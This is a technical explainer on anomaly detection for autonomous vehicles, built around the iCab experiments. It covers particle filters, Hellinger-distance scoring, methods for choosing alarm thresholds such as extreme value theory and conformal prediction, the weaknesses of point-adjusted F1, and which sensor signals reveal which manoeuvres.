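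The interacting multiple model filter, an older alternative, does not rely on random sampling. As Stamatelis and Alexandropoulos describe it, it runs one Kalman filter for every mode at every step and averages the results, weighted by each mode's probability. For the four words of the simplified lap, this would take less computation than 50 particles and could not overlook a corner. Kanapram and colleagues preferred the MJPF because its transition probabilities can depend on time, whereas the older filter usually has one fixed table. A particle can also record how long it has been in its word, which averaging would blur.

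### The Hellinger distance

Both the prediction and the measurement are uncertain, so the monitor compares two bell curves. One is centred on the predicted value and is as wide as the prediction's typical error. The other is centred on the reading and is as wide as the sensor's noise. The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how much two such curves, $p$ and $q$, overlap, and the Hellinger distance $\theta$ follows from it:

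$$BC = \int \sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}\;dx, \qquad \theta = \sqrt{1 - BC}$$

The coefficient falls from 1 for identical curves to 0 for curves with no overlap, while the distance rises from 0 to 1. Kanapram and colleagues introduced this score to the iCab work in 2019.

For two Gaussian curves with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$, the integral has a closed form:

$$BC = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}\right)$$

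If both standard deviations equal $\sigma$ and the means are $d$ apart, the coefficient becomes $\exp(-d^2/8\sigma^2)$. On the simplified lap, steering ranges over 20 degrees, so a typical error of 1 degree gives $\sigma = 0.05$ on the 0 to 1 scale. If the means are 0.02 apart, the coefficient is $\exp(-0.0004/0.02)$, about 0.980, and the distance is $\sqrt{0.020}$, about 0.14. If they are 0.15 apart, the coefficient is $\exp(-1.125)$, about 0.325, and the distance is about 0.82.

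| Gap in steering | Gap after scaling | Overlap (BC) | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4° | 0.02 | 0.980 | 0.14 |
| 1° | 0.05 | 0.882 | 0.34 |
| 3° | 0.15 | 0.325 | 0.82 |
| 6° | 0.30 | 0.011 | 0.99 |
| 20° | 1.00 | 0.000 | 1.00 |

If the errors in two signals are independent, their coefficients multiply. A steering gap of 2 degrees or a power gap of 10 watts gives a distance of 0.63 on its own, and the two together give 0.80.

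The 45 particles that were still in "turning in" after the wheels had reached −20 degrees each scored 0.80, while the other 5 scored 0. The monitor has to combine these 50 scores into one number. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who used a different score in 2018, took the median over the particles. Here the median would be 0.80, which is high for a normal corner, though it would last for only one sample. An average using the updated weights would be 0.44. Some short peaks in a monitor's output may therefore come from the filter changing words rather than from the vehicle.

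The distance depends on the spreads of the prediction and the sensor reading as well as the gap between their means, so changing the noise settings changes the scores. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the sensor 0.10, the distance is 0.32 even when the prediction is exactly right. Kanapram and colleagues report an average of 0.2 when the iCabs ran normally. A steering error of 0.57 degrees would produce that value if both spreads were 1 degree, but so would a perfect prediction whose spread was 1.5 times the sensor's.

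### Hellinger distance or plain residual

Kanapram and colleagues chose the Hellinger distance because it applies to vectors without negative elements, which suits their data because normalised values lie between 0 and 1. They also chose it because it is symmetric, unlike the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another common measure of the difference between distributions.

The first reason is mistaken because the square root in the formula applies to the densities $p$ and $q$, not to the data. Densities are never negative, so a steering angle of −20 degrees causes no difficulty. The model's rates of change are negative whenever a signal falls, and normalising the signals does not alter that. Scaling has no effect on the distance because it shrinks the gap and the spreads by the same factor. A gap of 3 degrees with spreads of 1 degree gives a distance of 0.82, as does a gap of 0.15 with spreads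 of 0.05.

Symmetry is a sounder reason. For two Gaussians with the same centre and spreads of 0.05 and 0.10, the KL divergence is 0.32 in one direction and 0.81 in the other, so using it requires choosing whether the prediction or the measurement comes first. The fixed range is also useful, because a steering gap of 10 degrees gives a KL divergence of 50, and one such sample could dominate the average of a lap. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Kanapram and colleagues also mention, is symmetric and bounded too, but it has no simple formula for two Gaussians.

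In the group's earlier work, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a score closer to the plain residual, a weighted distance between the measured and predicted positions. A residual keeps its units and has no upper limit, so it separates an error of 6 degrees from one of 20. With spreads of 1 degree, the Hellinger distance scores these errors as 0.99 and 1.00. However, a residual of 3 degrees is hard to interpret without knowing the noise. It is a large error when the spreads are 1 degree, but when they are 3 degrees the Hellinger distance is only 0.34.

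Engineers can also correct for noise without the Hellinger distance. *Integrated Navigation Algorithm Based on Multiple Fading Factors Kalman Filter* describes the traditional check, which compares the squared residual with its expected value times a safety factor above 1. In the steering example, the expected value is 2, the sum of the two variances, so a residual of 3 degrees has a square of 9, which is 4.5 times the expected value. The paper uses a running average instead, on the grounds that a single residual is prone to misclassification. With the usual setting, the newest residual makes up 51% of that average.

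For one signal with constant spreads, the Hellinger distance rises steadily with the size of the residual. Both scores then rank samples in the same order, and a limit on one has an exact equivalent on the other. They can disagree only when the spreads change, for instance between words, or when the monitor combines several signals. Kanapram and colleagues left a comparison of different scores to future work. *Graph-Powered Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Abnormality Detection in Ego-Things Network* (Kanapram, Marcenaro and colleagues, 2022), a later study of iCab's motor speed, returned to the plain residual. The iCab experiments therefore show that the Hellinger distance is a convenient scale, but give no evidence that it detects more anomalies.

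Using a Hellinger score also limits the choice of filter. Stamatelis and Alexandropoulos replace parts of the Kalman filter with neural networks, which learn from data how far to correct each prediction. Their filter estimated states more accurately than classical filters in several tests, and it needs neither the noise variances nor the transition table. But it builds on a design that does not calculate variances, so a monitor that used it would need another source for the variances in the Hellinger score.

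### Computing time

Kanapram and colleagues trained iCab's four pair models in 56 seconds (14 seconds each), including synchronisation, clustering and building the transition tables. One lap probably takes longer than that, so the vehicle could learn a new route during a short break. If training time grows in proportion to the data, training on the 24 hours of varied drives calculated in the previous section would take just under 4 hours.

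Scoring one lap of 800 samples took 20 seconds per model, or 0.025 seconds per sample. If the signals arrive every 0.11 seconds, one model uses 23% of the available time, and four models running one after another use 91%.

At its campus speed of 1.6 m/s, the vehicle moves 4 centimetres while one model calculates a score. At 100 km/h it would move 70 centimetres. Waiting for the next sample adds more delay. A fault that begins just after a reading can take 0.135 seconds to affect a score, and in that time the vehicle travels 22 centimetres at 1.6 m/s or 3.8 metres at 100 km/h. Stopping from 100 km/h on dry tarmac takes about 49 metres, so the delay is noticeable but tolerable. However, the code can score only 40 readings a second, so it could not keep up with a car that records 100, as some cars in the OpenLKA dataset do.

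Faster code would probably remove that limit. One update of a four-number Kalman filter takes very roughly 1,000 arithmetic operations, so 50 particles need about 50,000, which a processor performing a billion operations a second would finish in 0.05 milliseconds. The number of words is a more lasting concern because Kanapram and colleagues set the number of particles in proportion to the number of motion models. With the same code, a monitor that had learned ten times as many words might take 0.25 seconds per sample.

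### When no known word fits

When a sample falls outside every word the model has learned, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assign it to a "dummy" state, and the filter predicts no change. This works well for positions, because a moving vehicle keeps changing its position and the prediction stays wrong for as long as the vehicle drives through areas the model hasn't learned.

Steering and power behave differently, because they can be steady in an unfamiliar state. Suppose the vehicle from the simplified lap, which has only turned left, makes a right turn. While the wheels swing to +20 degrees, a prediction of no change is wrong by up to 4 degrees, and the Hellinger distance for steering climbs to 0.93. Once the wheels hold still, the Kalman filter catches up, halving the gap with each sample, and the distance falls to 0.63, 0.34 and 0.18. The score therefore looks normal for most of a four-second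 right turn, even though the model was learned from data with no right turns.

The score responds to unexpected changes but can miss unexpected values, even without the fallback, because the motion models predict changes and do not pull the signals towards the values seen in training. The words "straight" and "holding the turn", for example, also predict no change, whatever angle the wheels have reached. A monitor of steering and power should therefore treat a sample that matches no known word as an anomaly, even if its score is low. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' camera model flags a sample only if its state is unknown and its score is high. To detect a steady right turn, a monitor would have to flag samples that meet either condition.

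### When known words come in an unusual order

Suppose that the vehicle starts a left turn, abandons it halfway and straightens its wheels. It goes directly from "turning in" to "straightening", which never happened in training. The table gives this transition a probability of zero, so no particle samples it, the next prediction is wrong by at least 2 degrees, and the score jumps. The particles can still reach "straightening" in two steps, through "holding the turn", and usually do so within three or four samples. The predictions then fit again and the score drops, so an unfamiliar sequence of familiar movements produces a peak that lasts less than half a second.

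A familiar word that lasts too long may produce no peak. If the vehicle misses its corner and drives straight on at constant power, every prediction based on "straight" is correct. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues saw a related pattern when iCab stopped for a pedestrian. The position residual peaked, and the filter also stayed in two known states longer than it had in training, which was another sign of the anomaly.

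To catch such cases, the monitor has to score the words as well as the signals. Kanapram and colleagues did this in 2022 with the KL divergence between the distribution of words the model predicts, $\pi$, and the distribution it infers from the measurements, $\lambda$:

$$D_{KL}(\lambda \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_x \lambda(x)\,\log\frac{\lambda(x)}{\pi(x)}$$

When the current word is certain from the measurements, the score is the natural logarithm of 1 divided by that word's predicted probability. After "turning in", another sample of the same word scores 0.1 and a change to "holding the turn" scores 2.3. "Straightening" has a predicted probability of zero and would score infinity, so in practice an engineer would give unseen transitions a small probability, such as 0.001, which gives a score of 6.9.

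Their test used two iCabs driving in convoy, and each word combined the motor speeds of both vehicles. The model had already been trained on a drive in which only the follower braked for a pedestrian. On the next drive, the leader braked and the follower stopped behind it. The residual rose only for the leader, because the model had already learned the follower's stop. The score for the words also rose, because the model had not learned this combination of movements.

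Rare but normal transitions are a problem again when scoring words. With the single table from the simplified lap, the start of every ordinary corner has a probability of 0.007 and scores 4.9, not far below the 6.9 of a transition that never occurred. Tables that depend on the time spent in a word would give a lower score to a corner that comes at the usual moment, and a higher score to one that comes too early or not at all.

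## Setting the alarm level and counting errors

The monitor raises an alarm when a score passes a fixed limit, the alarm level. With a lower level, it catches more anomalies but also interrupts more normal drives. The iCab researchers used a level of 0.4 in one paper and 0.3 in another, for the same vehicles on the same route. They did not derive either number from a target for false alarms.

### The two iCab rules

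In the companion paper, Kanapram and colleagues set the alarm level at 0.4 by hand because the Hellinger distance averaged 0.2 in normal driving. Doubling the average does not determine how often normal samples exceed the level. Suppose prediction errors follow a bell curve and the average score is 0.2. If the score depends on one signal, about 11% of normal samples exceed 0.4. If it combines four numbers with independent errors, only about 0.5% do, because a large error in one number usually comes with smaller errors in the others.

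The 0.3 level comes from the feature-based paper, in which Kanapram and colleagues treat a sample as normal if at least half of the observation lies within the central 60% of the prediction. For one signal with equal spreads, this is easy to check. The central 60% of a bell curve reaches 0.84 standard deviations to either side of its centre. If a second curve of the same width slides sideways by $d$ standard deviations, the share of it that remains inside is

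$$\Phi(0.84 - d) - \Phi(-0.84 - d)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share falls to one half at a shift of about 0.68, which gives a Hellinger distance of 0.24. The iCab models follow four numbers, though: two signals and their rates of change. In four dimensions the same condition allows a shift of 0.89 and gives a distance of 0.31, which is probably where the 0.3 came from.

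The condition measures how much the prediction and the sensor reading overlap, not how rare the gap between them is. If each has a typical error of 1 degree, the gap exceeds 0.68 degrees about 63% of the time, even when the model is perfect. The iCabs' normal average of 0.2 suggests that the filter's noise settings happened to be larger than the real errors, which probably made the 0.3 level work better than this.

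Both papers also count some departures from the usual path as detected when the position model scored only about 0.2, which is the normal average and would not have triggered an alarm at either level.

### False alarms per hour

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of abnormal samples that score above the alarm level, and the false positive rate is the share of normal samples that do. A monitor that scores ten samples a second scores 36,000 an hour, so even a 1% false positive rate means 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. For one false alarm per eight-hour shift, the rate would have to be about 0.00035%.

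When anomalies are rare, a monitor can miss all of them and still have high accuracy, which is the share of all samples it classifies correctly. In *STREAM-VAE*, Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler (2025) tested a neural network on 40,000 samples from test drives, including 3,574 abnormal samples they had injected. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be 91% accurate on that data.

Lowering the alarm level raises both the true and the false positive rate. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots one against the other for every possible level, and the AUC is the area under this curve. The AUC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for scores that separate normal from abnormal perfectly. It is useful for comparing scores before choosing an alarm level, but most of the area comes from false positive rates too high for use in a vehicle.

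Özer and colleagues report an AUC of 0.755, but at a false positive rate of 1%, their model found only 11% of the abnormal samples, and no other model they tested did better. In data with the same mix of normal and abnormal samples, their model would flag about 390 abnormal samples and 360 normal ones. If only one sample in 10,000 were abnormal, it would flag an abnormal one about every two and a half hours and still produce 360 false alarms an hour.

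### Waiting for several high scores

One remedy is to raise the alarm only when the score stays high for several samples in a row, which removes the single-sample peaks that appear when the filter changes words. If successive errors were independent, a 1% false positive rate would produce three high scores in a row one time in a million, or about once every 28 hours.

Successive scores are far from independent. A slope or a gust of wind lasts for seconds, and the Kalman filter carries part of each error into its next estimate. In STREAM-VAE, each score covers a window of 100 samples and shares 99 of them with the next score. If a false high score has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the 360 high scores an hour form about 72 runs, and 64% of these last at least three samples. That leaves 46 false alarms an hour, more than 1,000 times as many as the multiplication gives. To reduce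 this to one an hour, the alarm would have to wait for about 20 high scores in a row, which takes two seconds.

A waiting rule therefore guarantees a false-alarm rate only if someone knows how long false runs last, and measuring that takes many hours of normal driving. The rule also misses short anomalies, such as the abandoned left turn in the previous section, whose peak lasts less than half a second.

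The vehicle keeps moving while the monitor waits:

| Speed | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s (iCab) | 0.16 m | 0.8 m | 3.2 m |
| 30 km/h | 0.8 m | 4.2 m | 17 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.4 m | 6.9 m | 28 m |
| 100 km/h | 2.8 m | 14 m | 56 m |

Whether such a delay is acceptable depends on how much room the vehicle has. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) uses a car 1.96 metres wide in an average lane of 3.31 metres, leaving 0.675 metres on each side. If a steering fault turns the car 2 degrees away from the lane direction, it reaches the edge of the lane after 19 metres, whatever its speed. A two-second delay is therefore just short enough at 30 km/h but too long at 50 km/h.

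### Fitting the tail of normal scores

An engineer can choose the alarm level from the scores of normal drives. The simplest way is to take a high quantile, as *FourStat* (2026) describes, such as the score that only 1% of normal samples exceed. But this doesn't work for very low false-alarm rates. With 1,600 normal scores, the data contain no direct evidence about the level that only one normal sample in a million would exceed.

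Peaks over threshold is a method for estimating such levels from the shape of the tail. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, adapted it to data streams and illustrate it with the North Sea flood of 1953. After the flood, Dutch scientists had to find a dike height that waves would almost never exceed, which meant estimating the chance of waves higher than any on record. For a monitor, the steps are:

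1. Take $n$ scores from normal drives, preferably ones that played no part in training.
2. Choose a preliminary limit $t$ that only a small share of them exceed, and count the $N_t$ scores above it.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard family of curves for tails, to the amounts by which these scores exceed $t$. The fit gives a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\gamma$.
4. Choose the acceptable chance $q$ that a normal sample triggers an alarm, and calculate the alarm level:

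$$z_q \approx t + \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left(\left(\frac{q\,n}{N_t}\right)^{-\gamma} - 1\right)$$

*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the top 2% of scores, which must contain at least 30 scores. One iCab lap has 800 samples and would supply only 16, so the example here uses two laps, which give 1,600 scores and 32 peaks. If $t$ is 0.35, $\sigma$ is 0.04 and $\gamma$ is −0.1, the alarm level is 0.51 for a $q$ of one in 10,000, or 3.6 false alarms an hour, and 0.60 for one false alarm a day.

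These levels depend heavily on the shape $\gamma$, which 32 peaks determine only to within about 0.16. If $\gamma$ were +0.1 instead, the level for one false alarm a day would be 1.01. The Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. Lowering $t$ gives more peaks, but *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) notes that ordinary scores then enter the fit and bias it.

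The method is meant to set a level that normal scores exceed with a probability of about $q$. It relies on a theorem that the tails of nearly all common distributions approach this one family of curves as $t$ rises. The theorem does not require a bell curve, but Siffer and colleagues assume independent samples from a distribution that stays the same. Their variant for drifting data first subtracts a moving average, which in a vehicle would also subtract a fault that worsened slowly. The spacecraft paper states that its chosen probability is a target, not a guaranteed false positive rate. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that the method can in principle reach rates too low for a plain quantile, but tests it only at 1% and 0.1%.

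### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a firmer guarantee and needs no curve. It ranks each new score among the scores from a calibration set, which consists of normal drives kept out of training. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the standard formula. When high scores indicate anomalies, it becomes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one}}{n + 1}$$

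The monitor raises an alarm when $p$ is at or below a chosen level $\alpha$. With one lap of 800 calibration scores, if seven of them match or exceed a new score, its $p$ is 8/801, just under 1%. The smallest possible $p$ is 1/801, or about 0.12%, so an $\alpha$ of 0.1% would never produce an alarm. Limiting false alarms to one a day requires about 864,000 calibration scores, or 24 hours of normal driving.

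A normal sample triggers an alarm with a probability of at most $\alpha$, for any model and any distribution of scores. But this guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets that could have been recorded. For one calibration lap of 800 independent scores and an $\alpha$ of 1%, the real false alarm rate could easily be anywhere between 0.4% and 1.8%. Bates and colleagues give a stricter version that holds for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but it can detect fewer anomalies.

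All this assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and new samples would not change their joint distribution. Driving data break this assumption because neighbouring samples depend on each other and conditions shift over time, the two problems that *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes. For example, a calibration lap on a calm morning is a poor guide to a windy afternoon. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own classical methods. Researchers are working on versions for time series, and *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) weights the calibration scores differently to allow for such shifts.

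A correct overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between situations. In the simplified lap, the wheels are turned or turning for 30% of the time. If every false alarm occurs during that time, a 1% overall rate means 3.3% in corners and none on the straights. Reuter and colleagues faced a similar problem when predicting how far a car with faulty actuators would stray from its path. They calibrated groups of cases separately so that the guarantee would hold within each group. A steering monitor could do this for straights and corners, but each group would need enough calibration data of its own.

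The time between samples matters as much as $\alpha$. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses an $\alpha$ of 0.001 on data sampled every 10 seconds, and reports an expected rate of one false alarm in about three hours. At ten samples a second, the same $\alpha$ would produce 36 false alarms an hour.

### Why point-adjusted F1 flatters detectors

Papers on this subject often report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

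$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Many evaluations first apply point adjustment. If the monitor flags any sample within an anomaly, they count every sample of that anomaly as detected. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives the usual reason, which is that one alert may be enough for an operator to react in time. In that paper's worked example, the adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without any change to the detector.

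Point adjustment raises the score of random guessing even more. Suppose a test has 10,000 samples, including ten anomalies of 100 samples each, and a program flags 2% of the samples at random. It flags about 20 of the 1,000 abnormal samples and 180 normal ones, for an F1 of 0.03. But each anomaly has an 87% chance of containing at least one flag. After point adjustment, the program is credited with detecting about 867 abnormal samples and still has only 180 false alarms, so its F1 rises to 0.85.

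*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed in theory and in experiments that random scores can reach the point-adjusted F1 of the best published methods. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) also warns against the measure. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports it, with a caveat and a stricter alternative, and Özer and colleagues report it alongside AUC and recall. Their results show how misleading it can be. VASP, one of the older models in their comparison, found 1.2% of abnormal samples at a 1% false positive rate, barely better than chance. Yet its point-adjusted F1 was 0.45, and 0.64 with the alarm level that best suited the test data.

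A monitor need not flag every sample of a fault, and some alternatives to point adjustment keep that principle. The composite F1 in *Entropy Causal Graphs for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2023) combines ordinary precision with the share of anomalies detected. The random program above scores 0.18 on it. PA%K applies the adjustment only if the detector has flagged at least K% of the anomaly. For vehicles, the most relevant variant in *Navigating the Metric Maze* counts an anomaly as detected only if the alarm comes within a set number of samples of the anomaly's start. Plain point adjustment, by contrast, gives full credit for an alarm in the last tenth of a second of a 30-second brake fault.

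Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the replacement measures with random scores on 250 data series. A single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector's AUC on 4% of the series, and the best of 41 attempts did so on 60%. With measures based on precision and recall, the share rose only to about 8%, so Lyu prefers them and wants researchers to disclose how many runs they tried.

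### What a buyer should ask for

A buyer or safety assessor needs the number of false alarms per hour of normal driving, the share of anomalies detected for each type of fault, and the delay between the start of a fault and the alarm. The slowest detections matter more than the average delay. All three figures must come from the same alarm level, which the supplier should fix before the test. Otherwise a supplier can report the detection rate from a low alarm level and the false alarm rate from a high one.

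The normal drives in the test must be new to the monitor, and they should include the slopes, loads and weather of the intended service, with separate results for each. They must also be long enough to show that false alarms are rare. If a monitor raises no false alarm in $T$ hours, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/T$ an hour, at 95% confidence. Four iCab laps take about six minutes, so four laps without a false alarm would be compatible with a rate of 30 an hour. Showing that the rate is below one a day would take 72 hours of driving without a false alarm.

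## Which signals reveal which manoeuvres

The signals a monitor uses affect how many anomalies it detects at a given alarm level. In experiments published in 2019 and 2020, Kanapram and colleagues compared several sets of signals from the iCab vehicle as it made a U-turn, stopped for pedestrians and drove around them. Steering and motor power were the only pair of internal signals that did well in every test.

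### The U-turn test

Kanapram and colleagues published the U-turn test in April 2019. One iCab began its usual anticlockwise lap of a rectangular route, met an obstacle, turned back and followed the route in the opposite direction. The seven models the team compared had learned only the normal lap, which has no U-turn and no right-hand corners.

To measure detection, they labelled each phase of the drive by hand. Entering the U-turn, leaving it and driving straight counted as normal. The U-turn itself and the corners driven in reverse counted as abnormal. Driving straight on the way back counted as normal even though the vehicle was facing the wrong way, which is reasonable for models that have no information about location.

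| Signals | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, power | 78.20% | 76.11% |
| Steering, velocity | 76.76% | 73.38% |
| Steering, velocity, power | 72.99% | 69.40% |
| Steering | 71.44% | 73.38% |
| Velocity | 70.71% | 70.64% |
| Velocity, power | 64.27% | 62.56% |
| Power | 60.44% | 62.68% |

Using steering and power, the model scored a random abnormal sample higher than a random normal one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even this model misclassified almost one sample in four. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret further because they depend on the alarm level and the share of abnormal samples, which the paper doesn't state.

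Labelling whole phases probably lowered every AUC in the table. The score can return to normal while the steering holds steady in an unfamiliar turn, but every sample of that turn is still labelled abnormal. Suppose a reversed corner lasts six seconds and the scores are high only during the two seconds when the steering changes. The monitor would detect every such corner, but its AUC would be only about 67%, because the other four seconds would look like normal driving. The models may therefore have detected more of the manoeuvres than the table suggests. A count of detected manoeuvres would show whether they did, but the paper gives results only per sample.

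### Why a third signal made detection worse

Adding velocity to steering and power lowered the AUC by 5 points. Adding power to velocity lowered the AUC by 6 points, but adding power to steering raised it by 7. Kanapram and colleagues report these differences without explaining them, so the explanations here are inferences.

One likely cause is noise from signals that the anomaly doesn't affect. The Hellinger distance combines the mismatches in all the signals, and the unaffected ones contribute only random errors. If an anomaly shifted the gap between predicted and measured steering by two standard deviations and left everything else unchanged, a score based on steering alone would have an AUC of 86%. Adding one unaffected signal would reduce the AUC to 82%, and adding a second would reduce it to 79%.

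Adding signals also spreads the same laps over more clusters. *Collective Awareness for Abnormality Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Thekke Kanapram, Patrone and colleagues, 2020) describes an iCab model with 35 letters for values and 35 for rates of change, which kept 442 of the 1,225 possible words. Four laps of 800 samples provide about seven samples per word. The transition table has 195,364 cells, but the laps contain only 3,199 transitions, so more than 98% of the cells must be zero. Many ordinary transitions on a new lap will therefore be missing from the table. A third signal makes this problem worse if it adds more words.

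The labels may also have lowered the scores for velocity and power. If iCab slowed down for the obstacle before turning, both signals changed during the entry to the U-turn, which is labelled normal. Detecting the braking would then have counted as a false alarm, even though the vehicle's behaviour had changed. Steering would not have caused this false alarm because the wheels were still straight.

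None of this explains why adding power to steering helped so much when power alone was nearly useless. Perhaps the tight turn loaded the motor, so both signals departed from their predicted values at the same moments, while their random errors rarely coincided. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Steering with power scored 1.4 points higher than steering with velocity in a single experiment, and another drive could easily reverse that order.

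### Stopping for a pedestrian and driving around one

The pedestrian tests compared the three pairs of internal signals and a model of position. Kanapram and colleagues first reported an emergency stop in the companion paper. Their longer paper, published in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* in December 2020, added a second stop and the drive around a pedestrian.

In the first stop, a pedestrian crossed in front of the leading iCab, which braked and waited. The follower received the leader's position over the network and stopped behind it. In the second stop, the pedestrian crossed in front of the follower, and the leader drove on. In the avoidance test, a single iCab steered around a stationary pedestrian at two places on its route.

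The table shows which models reacted to the first stop and to the avoidance:

| Signals | Leader stops | Follower stops behind it | Vehicle drives around a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, power | Yes | Yes, less strongly | Yes |
| Velocity, power | Yes, close to 1 | Yes | No |
| Steering, velocity | No | No | Yes |
| Position | No | No | Yes |

For the second stop, Kanapram and colleagues show results only for the pairing of steering with power. That pair's score rose in the follower, which had stopped, and stayed low in the leader, which had not. They assume the other pairs would behave as in the first stop, so the second stop adds no evidence about those pairs.

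The follower's reaction in the first stop was weaker because it slowed down gradually until it reached its minimum distance from the leader, so its signals changed less abruptly. When the vehicles set off again, velocity with power produced more peaks, close to 0.3. Kanapram and colleagues attribute them to the leader's strong acceleration while the gap between the vehicles was still too short. These peaks are borderline at the later paper's alarm level of 0.3 and would not trigger an alarm at the companion paper's level of 0.4.

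Thekke Kanapram, Patrone and colleagues report an AUC of 90.4% and an accuracy of 98.26% for detecting the leader's stop from steering and power. That accuracy is probably only slightly better than that of a monitor that never raises an alarm. In four other conditions, where lost radio messages degraded the data, they report an accuracy of exactly 97.64%, which is probably what such a monitor would score. If so, 19 of about 806 samples were abnormal, and the best result made 14 errors, compared with 19 for such a monitor.

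In a later paper, Kanapram and colleagues give a rate of four samples a second for their emergency-stop data. At that rate, the stop's 19 samples would cover about five seconds. If the training laps were sampled at the same rate, each 800-sample lap took 200 seconds at an average of 0.7 m/s. That is less than half the speed estimated earlier from the recordings of a human-driven iCab, and the four laps would have taken 13 minutes instead of six.

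The avoidance results are easier to explain. To go around a pedestrian and return to its original line, the vehicle must steer both ways, and the training laps contain no right turns. Velocity paired with power shows no anomaly, which Kanapram and colleagues attribute to neither signal changing much during the manoeuvre.

Turning should add little to motor power. At 2 m/s with the wheels at 10 degrees, the 600 kg example vehicle needs about 210 newtons of sideways force. The front tyres supply half of it, and because they point 10 degrees away from the vehicle's axis, about 18 newtons of their force pulls backwards. The motor needs 37 watts to overcome that pull, half the extra power it needs to accelerate with one more passenger. A small change in speed would also be hard to notice, because speed already varied on the normal laps.

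### Why steering and velocity missed the stop

The steering and velocity pair shows no anomaly during the stop, even though velocity falls to zero. Kanapram and colleagues say this is expected because the steering angle hardly changes, but that doesn't account for the change in velocity. The position model also shows no anomaly. They explain that the stopped vehicle was still on its normal path, but the model had also learned how fast position changes, and a stopped vehicle's position doesn't change.

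Later work shows that a stop is clearly visible in the velocity signal. In 2022, Kanapram and colleagues trained a model on motor speed alone. Its clusters of normal speeds had centres between 3.80 and 5.35, in units the paper does not state, so a standstill was far outside the normal range. The plain residual rose clearly when a vehicle braked for a pedestrian. The same group's joint model of both vehicles also used the plain residual, and it reacted to the stop from steering and velocity together. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had even detected a stop from position. So something in the processing of the 2019 and 2020 tests must have hidden the change.

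Scaling may explain this, though this is an inference. Kanapram and colleagues state that their normalised data contain no negative values, but with limits based on the speeds above, a standstill would have a scaled value of roughly −2.5. So either the training record included some time at a standstill, or the software calculated new limits for each drive. If it calculated new limits, the standstill would become 0, the same value as the slowest speed on a training lap, and the stop would look like an ordinary slow stretch of the route.

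Inertia may also have contributed. A vehicle braking at 2 m/s² from 1.6 m/s takes 0.8 seconds to stop, which gives the Kalman filter some time to follow the falling speed. The motor can stop drawing power between one sample and the next, so the sudden error in predicted power is larger. Once the vehicle has stopped, a prediction of no change in speed is correct. A few moderately high scores during braking could be hard to see on a plot of 800 samples, especially if the filter allowed for a lot of noise in the velocity.

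Rerunning the 2020 recordings with fixed limits would help to separate these explanations. If steering with velocity then detected the stop, scaling was the main cause. If it still missed the stop, the score or its noise settings would be the next thing to examine.

The pedestrian tests also do not show whether pairing signals helped. Both pairs that detected the stop included power, and both that detected the swerve included steering. The simplest explanation is that power revealed the stop, steering revealed the swerve, and velocity made no visible difference. Separate monitors for steering and power might have worked just as well. Only the U-turn test compared pairs with single signals, and there steering and power together did better than either alone.

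### How one vehicle detects trouble around another

The leader never braked in the second stop, so its own signals stayed normal. Kanapram and colleagues modelled the two vehicles' positions, which the vehicles share over the network, to let the leader detect that something had happened behind it.

The model starts by clustering each vehicle's positions into regions. It then goes through the normal laps and records how often each region of one vehicle coincides with each region of the other. On a new drive, it looks up the probability $M_{ij}$ for the current pair of regions, $i$ and $j$, and calculates the score

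$$\delta = 1 - M_{ij}$$

Suppose that when the leader was in region A during training, the follower was in region B 70% of the time and in region C 30%. Each pair's score is one minus its probability, so these pairs score 0.3 and 0.7. If the follower stops in region D while the leader drives on to A, the pair has a probability of zero and scores 1. The score rose while the pedestrian was in front of the follower, so the leader could detect a problem that its own steering and power did not reflect.

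This method needs only shared positions, but a normal pair of regions can score high if it is uncommon. In the example, an alarm level of 0.5 would flag the follower every time it was in region C. The method also takes time to react, because when the follower stops, the pair of regions stays the same until the leader enters another region. If the regions are 4 metres long and the leader drives at 1.6 m/s, this can take 2.5 seconds. If both vehicles stop at their usual distance, as in the first stop, the pair of regions remains familiar and the model does not detect the stop.

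The score also does not identify which vehicle has the problem. An unusual gap could mean that the follower has stopped, the leader has sped up, or one of them has the wrong position. Kanapram and colleagues describe the model as preliminary and propose adding control signals to it.

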